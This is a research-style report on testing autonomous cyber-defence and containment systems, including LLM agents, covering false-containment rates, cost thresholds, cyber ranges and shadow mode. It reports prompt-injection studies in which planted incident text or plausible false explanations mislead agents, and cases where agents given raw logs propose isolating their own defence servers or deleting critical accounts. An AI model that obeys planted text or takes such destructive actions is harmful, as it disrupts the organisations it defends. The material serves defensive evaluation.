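*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) partly explains the errors. It found that models flagged many benign activities as possible attacks, and their explanations suggested that unusual names and high volumes of activity had triggered the flags. A bulk-conversion script or a migration can have both. The explanations were fairly accurate for the real attacks the models found, so an analyst who learned to trust them in those cases might trust them too much on false alarms.

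People make these mistakes too. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate alerts, estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Its scoring gives missed attacks more weight, partly because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct security harm. That weighting is reasonable for an agent that only advises. But when an agent's verdict triggers the isolation of a server, a false alarm does direct harm, so an agent that scores well on such a test may be a poor choice for autonomous containment.

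### A simulated company with look-alikes

In a more recent simulation, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) models a company on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, with 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services. Besides attacks, the simulation includes a good deal of ordinary work, some of which resembles an attack, such as nightly backups, product launches and engineers using emergency access during an outage.

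The number of false alarms varied widely between detectors. Simple rules that match single events found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, so letting them trigger containment directly would have shut the company down. The best method used rules with exceptions for normal activity, added up the evidence about each person or machine and gave less weight to rules that fire often. It found 63% of the attacks with 11 false alarms a day.

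Canale then let a language model isolate anything it classified as malicious with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. The model took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against benign look-alikes, such as an engineer working on an incident, so its precision was at most 88%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 left 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrong, for a precision of about 91%. The higher threshold prevented 0.7 wrong containments a day, but also 1.3 correct ones.

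These precision figures depend on a high attack rate. The simulated company suffered 73 attacks in a day and a half. If attacks were fifty times rarer, or about one a day, the 14 correct actions would fall to about 0.3 a day. The 2 wrong actions would not change, because they come from ordinary work. Precision would then be about 12% with the same model and threshold.

The model also missed attacks that people would have caught. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, at a median of 8.9 minutes, while simulated analysts who reviewed every alert stopped 32, at a median of 28.7 minutes. Some of the difference came from attacks that the model dismissed as benign. The model cut human reviews from 76 a day to 6.

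A threshold on stated confidence works only if verdicts with higher stated confidence are more likely to be right. Canale also fine-tuned small models to judge alerts, and they all gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because the training examples all used that number. For these models, a threshold of 0.8 lets every verdict through and 0.95 blocks them all. Testers should sort the system's past verdicts by stated confidence and check that the more confident ones were right more often.

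A threshold that works well on one network may not work well on another. Canale set thresholds to allow ten false alarms a day in three simulated networks and applied them unchanged to seven others. The average stayed close to ten for most of the better methods, but each of them exceeded the limit in two to four of the seven networks.

### What Microsoft's 99% means

According to Microsoft's documentation, containment actions in Defender's automatic attack disruption keep a "confidence level of 99% or higher", where confidence means the precision of Microsoft's detectors on real production data. In its announcement of automatic isolation, Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device only above a threshold the company maintains at 99% precision.

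The documentation describes sensible precautions. Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, its version of shadow mode, then gradually releases those that meet its quality requirements to customers. Experts keep reviewing what the system does. To decide whether a detection was correct, Microsoft combines machine-learning outputs, evidence from its different products and expert-led classification. Defender also uses machine learning and combined evidence to decide when to act. If the two processes share a blind spot, Microsoft may count a wrong containment as correct in its statistics.

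The figure also describes detections, and a correct detection can lead to a wrong action. For example, Defender might detect a real attack but contain a healthy machine along with the infected ones. Microsoft does not explain how it counts such a case.

It also does not publish the number of actions per customer. A precision of 99% could mean one wrong containment in ten years at a small firm or several a week at a large one. An average over all customers can also hide bad results for a few. If 99 companies each had ten correct containments and one company had ten wrong ones, the overall precision would still be 99%. That one company may run unusual software that Defender misclassifies as malicious, and if so, the wrong containments will continue.

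The 99% figure also leaves out missed attacks. A detector can reach high precision by acting only on the most obvious attacks, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of attacks Defender contains. It also gives equal weight to a clerk's workstation and a payroll account.

The figure could still be right. Defender draws on evidence from email, accounts and devices before it acts, and the earlier arithmetic shows how much independent evidence can help. But there seems to be no outside measurement to confirm or refute the figure.

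The study closest to this question is by Prinos and Brush, who work for Horizon3.ai, a company that sells automated penetration testing. They ran their employer's attack software against eight machines protected by Defender. The laboratory had no ordinary users, so the study could not measure how often Defender disrupts legitimate work. They had also switched off some of Defender's cloud-based protection to keep conditions steady.

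On 18 May 2026, Defender's automatic containment produced 111 blocking events in a baseline test. Two days later, with the same settings, it produced 991. Alerts left over from earlier runs may explain part of the increase. Prinos and Brush found that such alerts raised the machines' risk ratings and made Defender intervene more, and they did not fully clear them until later in the study. Whatever the cause, a test on the first date would have given a customer a poor idea of how Defender would behave on the second.

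Prinos and Brush also examined a rule meant to block credential theft. Customers switch it on themselves, and it is separate from automatic containment, so its results are not evidence about the 99% figure. Of the 55 times the rule fired, 38 involved svchost.exe, a standard Windows process, and most of the rest involved other system software. A dashboard that only counted blocked events would have made all 55 look like successes.

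Customers can at least calculate precision for their own incidents, because Defender tags the ones in which it acted. A security team can review each of these to establish what really happened, but a couple of dozen correct containments would be far too few to confirm 99% precision.

### Errors that an attacker provokes

The errors described so far are accidental. An attacker can also cause them deliberately, and the error rate from normal operation then doesn't predict how often they will occur, because the attacker chooses the cases.

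OpenSec plants text in the material that the agent reads. Barnes counts a violation when the agent's tool request includes something found only in that text, such as a domain name. Obvious attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded in 0–7% of cases, depending on the model, long or multilingual attempts in 0–10%, and text written to fit the incident in 15–25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most restrained of the four models, had a violation rate of 20% with text written to fit the incident.

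These rates could overstate or understate how often planted text causes false containments. Barnes counts a violation even when an agent only searches the logs for a planted name. But if planted text makes an agent suspect a real, healthy server, the violation count may miss it, because the server's name also appears elsewhere. False containments were far more common than violations, so most of them probably happened without an attacker's influence.

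Canale found a similar pattern when attackers tried to make a model dismiss real attacks. Fixed instructions hidden in the data almost never worked, but plausible explanations of the activity often did. Against the weaker of two Gemini models, 22% of first attempts succeeded, and the share rose to 56% when the attacker could see the verdict and retry up to eight times. The stronger model, Gemini 4, was fooled in 17% of cases on the first attempt, and retrying did not raise that share. Instructing the model to treat all evidence as untrusted offers little protection here, because it still has to weigh a false explanation as evidence.

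An attacker can make a defence system shut out its own organisation by giving it grounds for high confidence that an attack is under way, even if no language model is involved. Enriquez calls this technique autonomous defence induced disruption. In his laboratory test, he simulated a hands-on intruder across several accounts, and Defender disabled all 18. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, which published Enriquez's paper, told CSO Online that attackers could use unconfigured automation to delay the response by disrupting administrators' accounts.

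A precision figure might not reveal this problem at all. If an attacker misuses an account, disabling it counts as a correct containment, and 18 correct containments can leave a domain that nobody can use. Prinos and Brush saw nearly the opposite in the same month. Defender contained essentially one account, the attacker's first foothold, and left alone the administrator accounts that the attacker also used. The two laboratories differed in too many ways to say why the results differed. Neither a test with one account nor an overall precision figure would have predicted either result, which is a reason to test with several compromised accounts.

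In 2006, before today's agents, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described what they called an allergy attack on defences that wrote their own filtering rules from suspicious traffic. An attacker could shape that traffic so that the defence wrote a rule matching legitimate requests and then blocked them. In a later paper, Chung and Mok argued that checking each new rule against a stored sample of normal traffic does not stop more advanced versions of the attack.

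### Tests for wrong containments

The simplest test is to run the system with no attacker while people do ordinary work, including work that looks suspicious, such as backups, migrations, software launches and emergency repairs. Every containment is then false, so testers can count false containments per day without adjusting for the number of attacks. They should record this count for each class of asset.

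To test whether planted evidence misleads the system, testers can run each incident twice. Both runs include the same attack on one machine, but in the second, an email, file name or log field that an outsider could have written points to a different, healthy machine. If the system contains the healthy machine only in the second run, the planted text caused the mistake. Each pair needs repeating because language models can vary from run to run. Testers should try both crude and plausible text, and should have several attempts with feedback, as a patient attacker would. Paired runs can also show whether planting a plausible innocent explanation for the attack stops the system from containing the machine under attack.

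Spoofed sources need their own test, because the sender of network traffic can sometimes forge the source address. In an isolated test network, testers make suspicious traffic appear to come from an important internal server. The system should look for confirmation in a record that the sender does not control, such as the server's own EDR data, and ask a person if it finds none. The system fails if it blocks the server based on the address alone.

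Some systems learn a baseline of normal behaviour from past activity, which an attacker who is already inside can influence. Axelsson noted in 2000 that an attacker might train such a system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. A bad baseline can also make legitimate work look suspicious. In Canale's simulation, detection using baselines that ignored the time of day flagged nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 suspicious surges in data copying. Testers can train one copy of the system on a clean record and another on a record with attacker activity added or a month-end removed, then run both on the same week of ordinary activity. The difference in false containments shows how much the change to the training record affects the system's errors.

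The results from Prinos and Brush suggest that testers should also run the same ordinary day twice, first on a clean system and then after a week of unresolved alerts. If the second run produces more containments, an attacker could make wrong containments more likely by setting off a series of minor alerts, and a security team could do the same unintentionally by falling behind with its queue.

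## What does a wrong containment cost?

Precision counts all wrong containments equally, whether they cut off a clerk for an afternoon or stop a company from taking payments. To set the confidence level at which the system acts, an organisation has to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake and compare it with the damage that prompt containment prevents.

### The rule for acting now

The threshold for acting is still *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of a wrong containment and *L* is the loss that acting now avoids. Few organisations would leave an alert unanswered for ever, so the realistic alternative to acting now is to wait for an analyst, rather than to do nothing as in the earlier examples. A real attack does some damage, *D*₁, even if the system acts now, and a larger amount, *D*₂, if it waits, so *L* is *D*₂ − *D*₁.

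Suppose a ransomware attack would eventually do $100,000 of damage, but an analyst would stop it after $5,000. Acting at once then saves at most $5,000. If a wrong containment costs $400, the threshold is 7.4%. An organisation that used the $100,000 instead would get a threshold of 0.4% and let the system act on much weaker evidence than it should. At night, when no analyst is awake, the $100,000 may be about right, so the threshold for the same machine can be lower.

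*L* must also account for the disruption that a correct containment causes. For example, an infected payroll server does no useful work while it is isolated, and that loss is part of *D*₁.

### A workstation and a payment server

Suppose *C* is $400 and *L* is $40,000 for a clerk's workstation. The threshold is then 400/40,400, or about 1%. If *C* is $200,000 and *L* is $300,000 for a payment server, the threshold is 200,000/500,000, or 40%. The table shows how the two values of *C* might arise. All the figures are invented.

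| Part of *C* | Workstation | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service × time to restore | $1 a minute × 180 minutes = $180 | $3,000 a minute × 50 minutes = $150,000 |
| Dependent services | None | Refunds and order confirmations, $40,000 |
| Staff time | 4 hours at $55 = $220 | $10,000 |
| Safety harm | None | None |
| Total | $400 | $200,000 |

Services that depend on a server can take longer to recover than the server itself. If a payment server is unreachable for 50 minutes, staff may spend the next day matching orders to payments by hand. The time of day also matters. Isolating an idle workstation at night disrupts little work, but the workstation may stay isolated until morning.

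The largest item in the server's column grows in proportion to the time it takes to restore the server. If a rehearsed rollback halved the outage and the harm to dependent services, *C* would fall to $105,000 and the threshold would fall to 26%.

Some estimates need more care than others. A true *L* of only $4,000 for the workstation would raise the threshold to 9%, and a strong ransomware alert would still exceed it. But if the true *L* for the payment server were $30,000, the threshold would be 87%, and the system should probably leave the decision to contain it to people. An organisation with limited time for this exercise should therefore spend most of it on servers.

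The threshold also gives a target for tests, because containment saves more than it costs on a class of machines only if its precision on that class is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). In the invented month at the start, the system made 18 correct containments and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 26%. If all of them had been on workstations like this one, where the threshold is 1%, containment would have saved $720,000 and cost $20,000. If they had all been on payment servers, where the threshold is 40%, it would have saved $5.4 million and cost $10 million.

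### Published ways of pricing mistakes

Researchers worked out similar methods for intrusion detectors more than twenty years ago. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, divide the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion by the cost of responding to a false alarm. Call this ratio *r*. If *b* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the expected cost per event is

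min{*r*(1 − *d*)*b*, (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)} + min{*rdb*, *f*(1 − *b*)}

in units of one false response. The first term covers events that raise no alarm and the second covers those that do. In each case the operator takes the cheaper of two options, ignoring the event or responding to it. The best setting for a detector is the one with the lowest total.

Their worked example uses a 1998 test that imitated traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions a day. With *r* at 500, the best setting for one detector caught 72% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.015%. That comes to about 31 real alarms and 99 false ones a day, for a precision of 24%. This is well above the threshold, which can also be written as 1/(1 + *r*) and is 0.2% here.

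For the payment server, *r* is only 1.5. Acting on those alarms would lose money, since their precision of 24% is below the 40% threshold. But the same detector had a stricter setting that caught 60% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.002%. That setting would give about 26 real alarms and 13 false ones a day, a precision of 66%. So an organisation may want to run one detector at different settings on different machines.

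The basic formula leaves out late responses and assigns no cost to a correct response. Lee, Fan and colleagues include both in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*. They estimate damage by multiplying a base score for the type of attack by the importance of the target, which ranges from 1 point for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall or DNS server. If the response comes when the attack is partly complete, they add a share of the damage to the cost of responding. If responding would cost more than the damage from the attack, the system should only log the attack. Most network scans fall into this category under their scoring, with a base damage of 2 and a response cost of 5 to 7.

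Lee and colleagues add a penalty to false alarms for disrupting legitimate work. This penalty can equal the damage from a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, which suits containment because a wrongly isolated server is as unavailable as one an attacker has flooded with traffic.

A drawback of their scores is that the threshold may not depend on the target's importance, which cancels out of *C*/(*C* + *L*) if it multiplies the damage, the response cost and the penalty alike. For an intruder who gains full control of a machine from an ordinary local account, the base scores give a threshold of about 54% on every machine, from a spare workstation to the main firewall. To get different thresholds for different machines, an organisation has to score the harm from an attacker controlling a machine separately from the harm of the machine being unavailable.

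Commercial tests also put a price on mistakes. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) estimates what each of 12 products would cost a company with 5,000 computers over five years. Testers open clean files, visit clean websites and run administrators' tools and scripts. The test adds $1.76 million to a product's estimated cost if it wrongly blocks one of these scenarios, $8.8 million if it blocks two or three, and $35.2 million if it blocks more than five. A false alert that blocks nothing costs three-quarters as much as a false block.

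These charges can exceed the price of the product. Elastic's product wrongly blocked one clean scenario, which added $352 per computer to a five-year price of $167. Palo Alto Networks' product also wrongly blocked one. Three other products raised false alerts without blocking anything, and seven did neither.

For the basic charge, AV-Comparatives took a 2015 estimate of what companies waste each year on inaccurate security intelligence and raised it for inflation, so the charge is a poor guide to the cost of an outage. For the payment server in the table, a false alert would take up at most $10,000 of staff time, while a false isolation would cost $200,000. A ratio of three to four therefore puts the two costs far too close together.

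Delaying people's work incurs a separate charge, for example when a product holds an unknown file while the vendor analyses it. Holding one clean file for more than 20 minutes costs $17.6 million, ten times the charge for blocking it outright. None of the 12 products incurred a delay charge. In the next edition, which AV-Comparatives published in September 2026, 11 of 14 products passed (PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026)).

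### Harms that money represents badly

*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes expressing resources, labour and attack damage all in dollars. Lee and colleagues are wary of this, citing earlier work on risk analysis which found that attempts to quantify every factor usually mislead because some cannot be reduced to dollars. They recommend judging relative sizes instead.

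Suppose a hospital lets its containment system isolate the server that delivers laboratory results. If the hospital puts a price on harm to a patient, a large enough saving from avoided ransomware will always justify the risk of isolating it. Most hospitals would rather bar the system from acting on that server. Waiting for a person to decide is still risky, because ransomware on the server could also harm patients, but that person knows what is happening on the wards.

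A wrong containment can also harm people outside the organisation. If a council wrongly blocks its own payment system, a carer may not get paid that week, and the council's accounts won't record the harm to her. Average cost also doesn't show whether a company could survive the worst case. A 1% chance of a $50 million outage has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $500,000, but a small company might survive the loss and not the outage. For such a company, a cap on simultaneous containments is worth more than the amount it takes off the expected cost.

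Sometimes nobody can estimate *C* beforehand. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of resetting the password of a Windows domain's built-in Administrator account. Services, scheduled tasks and saved sessions across the network may have stored the old password, and there is no reliable way to list them before the reset breaks them. Staff also need this account to recover the domain. Boboila and colleagues therefore let their system restrict the account but leave the reset to people. The restriction also does more harm the longer it lasts, and it is hard to know when to lift it, because a stolen password still works after every visible trace of the theft has gone.

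### Damage and disruption on a Swedish cyber range

Few studies measure both sides of this trade-off. One of the most useful comes from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the Swedish Defence Research Agency. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests on a network of 37 virtual machines for tracking maintenance, buying spare parts and storing salary data. Simulated users sent emails, opened files and worked on remote desktops. A simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other machines with tools that intruders also use.

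An automated attacker called Lore had two hours, roughly the time it needs to reach its goals when nobody defends the network. Its guided form headed for the payroll server by the fastest route, while its exploratory form chose machines more randomly and had more techniques available.

The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds. It could switch off a machine or block the machine's traffic to other parts of the network, and it had no command to reverse either action. Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated defenders:

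- one that did nothing;
- a fixed rule that acted on any asset with a sign of attack;
- an agent that learned by reinforcement in a simulator;
- a second learned agent whose training included false and missed alerts, each at a rate of 1%.

Five people with log analysis experience also did the task, using a monitoring dashboard and a web form that offered the same two actions.

To score the results, an outside party had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The cost at each step was

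Σ (confidentiality + integrity) over compromised machines + Σ availability over machines switched off + ½ Σ availability over machines blocked

The penalty for the payroll server, for example, was 7 points a step while the attacker controlled it, 5 while it was off and 2.5 while its traffic was blocked. A two-hour episode has about 240 steps, so the penalty for keeping this server off throughout would be about 1,200 points.

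The study covered 134 episodes, about 30 for each type of automated defender. The table gives the average costs when simulated users were present. "Damage" is the cost of compromised machines, and "disruption" is the cost of the defender's own actions.

| Defender | Guided: damage | Guided: disruption | Guided: total | Exploratory: damage | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
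| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned agent, noisy training | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing resulted in a lower total of damage and disruption than any of the automated defences. The agent with noisy training prevented 1,228 points of damage but caused 4,157 points of disruption. The other learned agent allowed the least damage but had by far the highest total. Its disruption was equivalent to keeping about ten top-rated machines switched off for the full two hours.

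The exploratory attacker did much more damage when left alone, and against it the agent with noisy training scored about a fifth better than taking no action. The agent's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745 points, partly because it let the attacker into the staff workstations in some episodes.

Disruption includes the effects of correct containments, so it isn't a direct measure of mistakes. Runs without simulated users help separate the two. Against the guided attacker, the better agent's disruption was 1,541 points without users and 4,157 with them. The other learned agent's disruption rose from 5,491 to 11,770. Most of the increase came from actions against ordinary work. In separate runs with no attacker, the simulated users roughly doubled the false alert rate, from 1.7% to 3.3% for each kind of attack sign at each step. Both rates are above the 1% used in the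 better agent's training.

The same figures show how serious an attack has to be before the better agent is worth using. If an organisation cares more about intrusions and multiplies all the damage scores by *m*, the agent beats doing nothing when *m* exceeds the disruption it causes divided by the damage it prevents. Against the guided attacker, this threshold is 1,541/(2,904 − 1,673), or about 1.25, without users and 4,157/(2,883 − 1,655), or about 3.4, with them. In a test without users, the agent would therefore have looked almost worth using. Against the exploratory attacker with users present, the threshold is 0.71, so the agent would beat doing nothing even if damage mattered somewhat less than the scores assume.

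Doing nothing represents a network that nobody looks at for two hours, so it is the right comparison only when nobody else is watching. The people in the study watched their network from the start, and the better agent's cost was about twice theirs against the guided attacker and three times theirs against the exploratory one. These figures support using the agent only when no analyst is available and the attacker would do a lot of damage in that time. However, the sample was only five people, and they worked from the dashboard while the agents received a simplified record of the alerts. Only one of the three people who faced the guided attacker did better than doing nothing.

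Several features of the experiment probably made the automated defenders look more disruptive than they had to be. A machine that an agent wrongly switched off in the fifth minute stayed off until the end, whereas a real analyst might have restored it in ten minutes. Nyberg and colleagues also translated alerts into attack signs in a way that favoured catching attacks over avoiding false alarms. And because of a technical mistake, the machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software, so no defender could remove the attacker from it. The attacker's scans kept raising alerts, and the agents could do little in response except block more connections.

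The scoring had the opposite bias on shared services. A staff workstation and the domain controller both had an availability rating of 5, and the scoring did not count the loss of services that depend on a machine. Switching off the domain controller therefore counted the same as switching off one workstation, even though it could stop people logging in across the network. Nyberg and colleagues accept that a single cost figure may miss what users and operators need, and they consider the approach far from practical because false alerts affect it so strongly.

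They also dropped the defenders' ability to remove user accounts before the evaluation. Lore mostly took over the root account, which has full control of a machine, and removing that account broke the machine.

### Acting early on weak evidence

The rule compares acting now with waiting for a person, but a system can also wait briefly and gather more evidence itself. Boboila and colleagues argue that the best moment to act almost always comes before certainty is highest, because by then the attacker has moved on. In the first tier of their system, BlueSTAR, fixed rules respond at once to unmistakable signs of attack. In the second, a language model adds actions based on a summary of weaker signs and a record of what the system has already tried.

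The tests used two ranges that combined an office network with industrial controls. In one scenario, the intruder used stolen administrator credentials to ask a domain controller for the scrambled passwords of every account. Domain controllers routinely send one another the same kind of request, so a fixed rule against it would fire constantly. The rules were therefore not triggered until the intruder reached a finance workstation, and the response was an attempt to end the intruder's session. It failed because the technique left no session to end, and all five target files were gone within six minutes.

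With the language model added, the system detected that the request did not fit the normal traffic between domain controllers. It blocked the Administrator account from logging in over the network and isolated the finance workstation before the intruder copied any files. The intruder had already obtained the passwords, but the system protected all five files in each of three runs.

Early action was right here because there was an attack, but whether it is right in general depends on how many harmless requests look the same. Suppose that 20 of 100 suspicious requests are real attacks, and that immediate containment saves $300,000 in each real attack and costs $50,000 each time it is wrong. Acting on all 100 saves $6 million and costs $4 million, a net gain of $2 million. The system could instead wait for a second sign, which follows 18 of the real attacks and 2 of the harmless requests. If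 containment at that point saves only $60,000 per attack, the net gain is $980,000, so it is better to act early even though four in five of the early actions are wrong. Waiting is better if containment would still save $200,000 per attack, because the net gain is then $3.5 million.

In both versions, the 20% chance of an attack is above the 14% threshold, so acting now is better than leaving the alert to a person. To choose between acting now and checking again, testers also have to measure how fast *L* shrinks while the system gathers evidence.

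BlueSTAR's score is not much help with that choice. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines how far the attacker has reached, the harm done to the main assets, and a penalty for the defender's unnecessary disruption. In the stolen-credentials scenario, the full system scored 0.390 and the rules alone 0.146. The penalty applies only to machines where the attacker is not present. It counts isolations at 1.0 and restarts at 0.3, gives more weight to machines close to critical systems, and can remove at most 20% of the score. In another scenario, the language model isolated a domain controller that the intruder was using, and wrote that it accepted the loss of availability. That action carried no penalty, regardless of how many people it locked out. Blocking the Administrator account carries none either. The scores show that acting early contained the intruder better, but an organisation would have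 to judge for itself whether the disruption was worth it.

Boboila and colleagues also gave a language model the raw security logs instead of the summary, and recorded its actions without executing them. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, chose 469 actions during one attack, of which 18 were correct. Of the rest, 313 would have isolated the defence system's own machine, and five would have deleted an account belonging to the server that issues the network's digital certificates, destroying the certificate service. With the summary, the same model took four actions, all correct. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also failed on the raw logs. In a sample of 20 calls, it tried to isolate an engineering workstation for the industrial controls 11 times and the defence system's EDR server 9 times. GPT-4o mini's five deletions were about 1% of its actions, but rebuilding the certificate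 service could easily take more work than undoing all 313 isolations.

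## What test conditions are realistic enough, and how many trials are needed?

On the KTH cyber range, Nyberg and colleagues found that the better of their learned agents caused 2.7 times as much disruption against the guided attacker when simulated users were active as when they were not. A test on a quiet network would have missed this. But realistic tests are slow and sometimes risky, so an organisation can run fewer of them. Because a handful of trials cannot rule out rare mistakes, it needs several kinds of test.

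### From simulation to live use

In a simulation, a workstation may be just a few values in memory, one of which records whether an attacker controls it. Isolating the workstation changes another value. An incident can run in a fraction of a second, so testers can try thousands of networks and attackers and quickly discard an agent that isolates machines indiscriminately. But they can't discover anything that the simulator's designers left out. If the simulator doesn't include the ordering system's dependence on a DNS server, isolating that server will seem almost harmless.

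*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the advice of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government who met online in November 2025. It divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers differences in the network, its users and its attackers. The modelling gap covers how a simulator turns events into the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that an agent learns from. Some simulators provide what the participants called "magic" observations, which no real sensor could supply, such as a list of the compromised machines. Many also make the attacker and defender take turns, whereas a real attacker keeps working while an isolation command is on its way. An agent can learn to exploit such quirks, score very well and then behave unpredictably on a real network.

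A cyber range runs real operating systems and security software, so an isolation command can fail, logs can arrive late, and services that depend on an isolated server stop. Testers can let ransomware run to the end, or time the recovery of a wrongly isolated server, without harming anyone. But ranges are small and orderly. Nyberg and colleagues found only a handful of earlier studies that had tested learned agents on realistic networks, all with fewer than ten machines, and their own network had 37. A real company may have thousands, including old servers whose purpose staff have forgotten and discover only when the servers are isolated.

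In a replay test, testers feed the system the logs of a past incident and record which actions it chooses. Every version of the system gets the same input, which makes comparisons easy, and the logs can come from the organisation's own network, including its unusual software. But the recording can't respond to the system's actions. If the system isolates the first infected workstation in the third minute, the logs still show the attacker reaching the file server in the tenth. Testers can therefore score the system's first action with some confidence, but later actions with much less. A language model may also have been trained on accounts of a well-known incident and use them to predict how it ends.

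Testers can also replay the same events in different log formats. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) did this with an invented ransomware intrusion. The formats for the Elastic and Splunk products keep a program and its network connection in one record, while the monitoring tool osquery puts them in separate rows that share a process number. A simple rule-based agent detected all five steps of the attack in every format, but in osquery's rows it failed to link two of them to the program responsible. A detection score would not have revealed this failure, which matters because a containment system has to identify what to stop. An agent that matched up the rows made no such errors. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 identified all five steps in the Elastic and Splunk formats but only one in osquery's, in what appears to be a single run of each. An organisation should therefore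 test a system on logs in the format it uses.

In shadow mode, the system watches the real network and records what it would have done. This is the only safe way to measure how often it would contain the wrong thing during the organisation's real work and at the real rate of attacks. Prinos and Brush cite Microsoft's advice to run Defender's blocking rules in audit mode for 30 days before enforcing them. Thirty days will usually include one month-end, but probably not the year-end.

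Shadow mode never shows the side effects of acting. A proposal to isolate a server produces the same log entry whether the isolation would have gone unnoticed or stopped the payroll. Shadow mode also doesn't show whether the command would have worked, whether anyone could have reversed it, or whether it would have set off a chain reaction. For example, if a live system cuts off a login server, hundreds of machines start retrying, and the system may misclassify the retries as an attack and act again.

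Because nothing changes after a proposal, the system may propose the same isolation every minute for an hour, and testers should count these as one proposal. Someone then has to decide whether each proposal was right, preferably before reading the system's explanation.

Limited live use lets the system act on a small group of machines, such as 50 office workstations. Real people lose their connections, so the organisation learns how soon they complain, what else breaks and how long it takes to release a machine. If testers choose the machines at random, a large difference in outages between them and similar machines is probably due to the system. A group this small may go a year without a real attack, so testers also have to run authorised simulated ones. Good results on workstations are weak evidence that the system will work well on servers, which do different work and support more services.

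### Two environments in the UK programme

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a four-year research programme that ended in March 2025. The programme separated building agents from testing them. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led development and the defence company QinetiQ led evaluation, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*.

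In April 2025 QinetiQ published a summary of its test process. Evaluators work in cycles, identifying and estimating the main risks, gathering evidence to reduce the uncertainty, and updating their estimates. QinetiQ demonstrated the process on agents that Frazer-Nash, Applied Data Science Partners and BMT had trained in PrimAITE, an open-source simulator from QinetiQ and Dstl. QinetiQ evaluated the agents in PrimAITE and then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a cyber range of virtual machines. Both environments represented a military communications network with two types of automated attacker and a variety of users.

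The evaluators scored agents on mission success criteria, which measure how far the network's users achieved four objectives. A mistaken containment action lowers the score whenever it stops something a mission needs, so nobody has to set a penalty for each action in advance. A mission score would also reflect the loss of dependent services, which the KTH scoring left out.

QinetiQ compared results with and without attacks, and checked whether the agent harmed the missions when nobody was attacking. The invented figures in the table show why that check matters.

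| Mission success | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 95% | 40% |
| Defender running | 88% | 80% |

The defender adds 40 points during an attack and subtracts 7 points the rest of the time. Running it permanently is therefore worthwhile only if the network is under attack more than about 15% of the time (40*q* > 7(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of time under attack). A test made up entirely of attacks would have shown only the 40-point gain.

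QinetiQ's summary mainly describes a method and contains no scores. It reports that the move to PalisAIDE exposed differences in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make agents more robust. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by James Short, which says the transfer had some success but took a lot of engineering.

The evaluators were independent of the firms that trained the agents, but QinetiQ's side of the programme also supplied the training environments. A mistaken assumption in PrimAITE could therefore have affected both training and the first round of evaluation, which is a good reason to have a second environment. The evaluators also passed their findings back to the developers, which improves the agents. After a few rounds, however, the developers have in effect tuned the agents to the test, so evaluators should keep some scenarios hidden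 until the end.

### When part of the test range keeps changing

Prinos and Brush's June 2026 framework tests agents that choose the settings of Microsoft Defender, a commercial EDR product. Defender also acts by itself, which complicates the tests because the range contains a second autonomous defender that the testers don't control.

Prinos and Brush ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small security model from Cisco in four paired trials, with 20 penetration tests over nine days. The test range had eight machines, one running Linux, across three Windows domains. In each round, the language model chose policies from a fixed list and the framework applied them. NodeZero, Horizon3.ai's attack software, then ran for one to two hours. Afterwards, the framework combined NodeZero's records with Defender's and gave the result to the model for the next round.

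In the 16 tests after the baselines, Defender recorded 4,758 blocks, of which only 51, about 1%, came from rules that the models had switched on. Nearly all the rest came from Defender's automatic containment. A tester who looked only at the total would have credited the models with thousands of blocks they did not cause.

Testers also need a record from the attacker's side. Defender's logs were a poor record of the experiment because Microsoft designed them for analysts. For the rules that the models switched on, Defender reports each process at most once an hour, so 50 blocked attempts can look like one. Neither of the two main rules logged a block within a minute of a matching attack step. NodeZero's records listed 15 actions that Defender seemed to have stopped, but two of them had no matching entry in Defender's logs.

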